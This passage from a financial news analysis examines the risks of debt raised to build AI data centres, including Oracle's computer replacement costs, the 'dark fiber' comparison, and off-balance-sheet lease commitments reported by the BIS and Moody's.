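For the campus to keep earning money, Oracle also has to keep replacing its computers. If it replaces them every six years, it will need two more sets before the notes mature in 2045. At today's prices, they would cost another $80 billion, more than five times the issuer's debt. Oracle would owe the rent even if it didn't buy them, but it might not be able to pay if the computers stopped being profitable across all its sites.

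Investors have partly accounted for this. MTS cites a Hyperion buyer who liked the gradual repayment because investors would get principal back even if AI ran into trouble later. But on the schedule assumed for Saline, the issuer would still owe 62% of the principal in late 2038, probably long after Oracle's first computers had been retired.

Goldman quotes a comparison with the "dark fiber" of the 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed. Much of that cable remained usable for decades, yet many investors lost money because too few customers paid for it in time. The example suggests that weak demand is a greater danger to long bonds than aging equipment, because even a solid building brings in no rent to cover interest if it has no tenant.

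According to Capacity, an analysis by the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, found that much of the borrowing for AI sits in separate companies that raise money privately and rely on long leases, so it doesn't appear as ordinary corporate debt. That makes it hard to see how many investors depend on the same few tenants. Moody's found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had $969 billion of lease commitments at the end of 2025, about twice as much as a year earlier. More than two-thirds of the total wasn't yet on their balance sheets.
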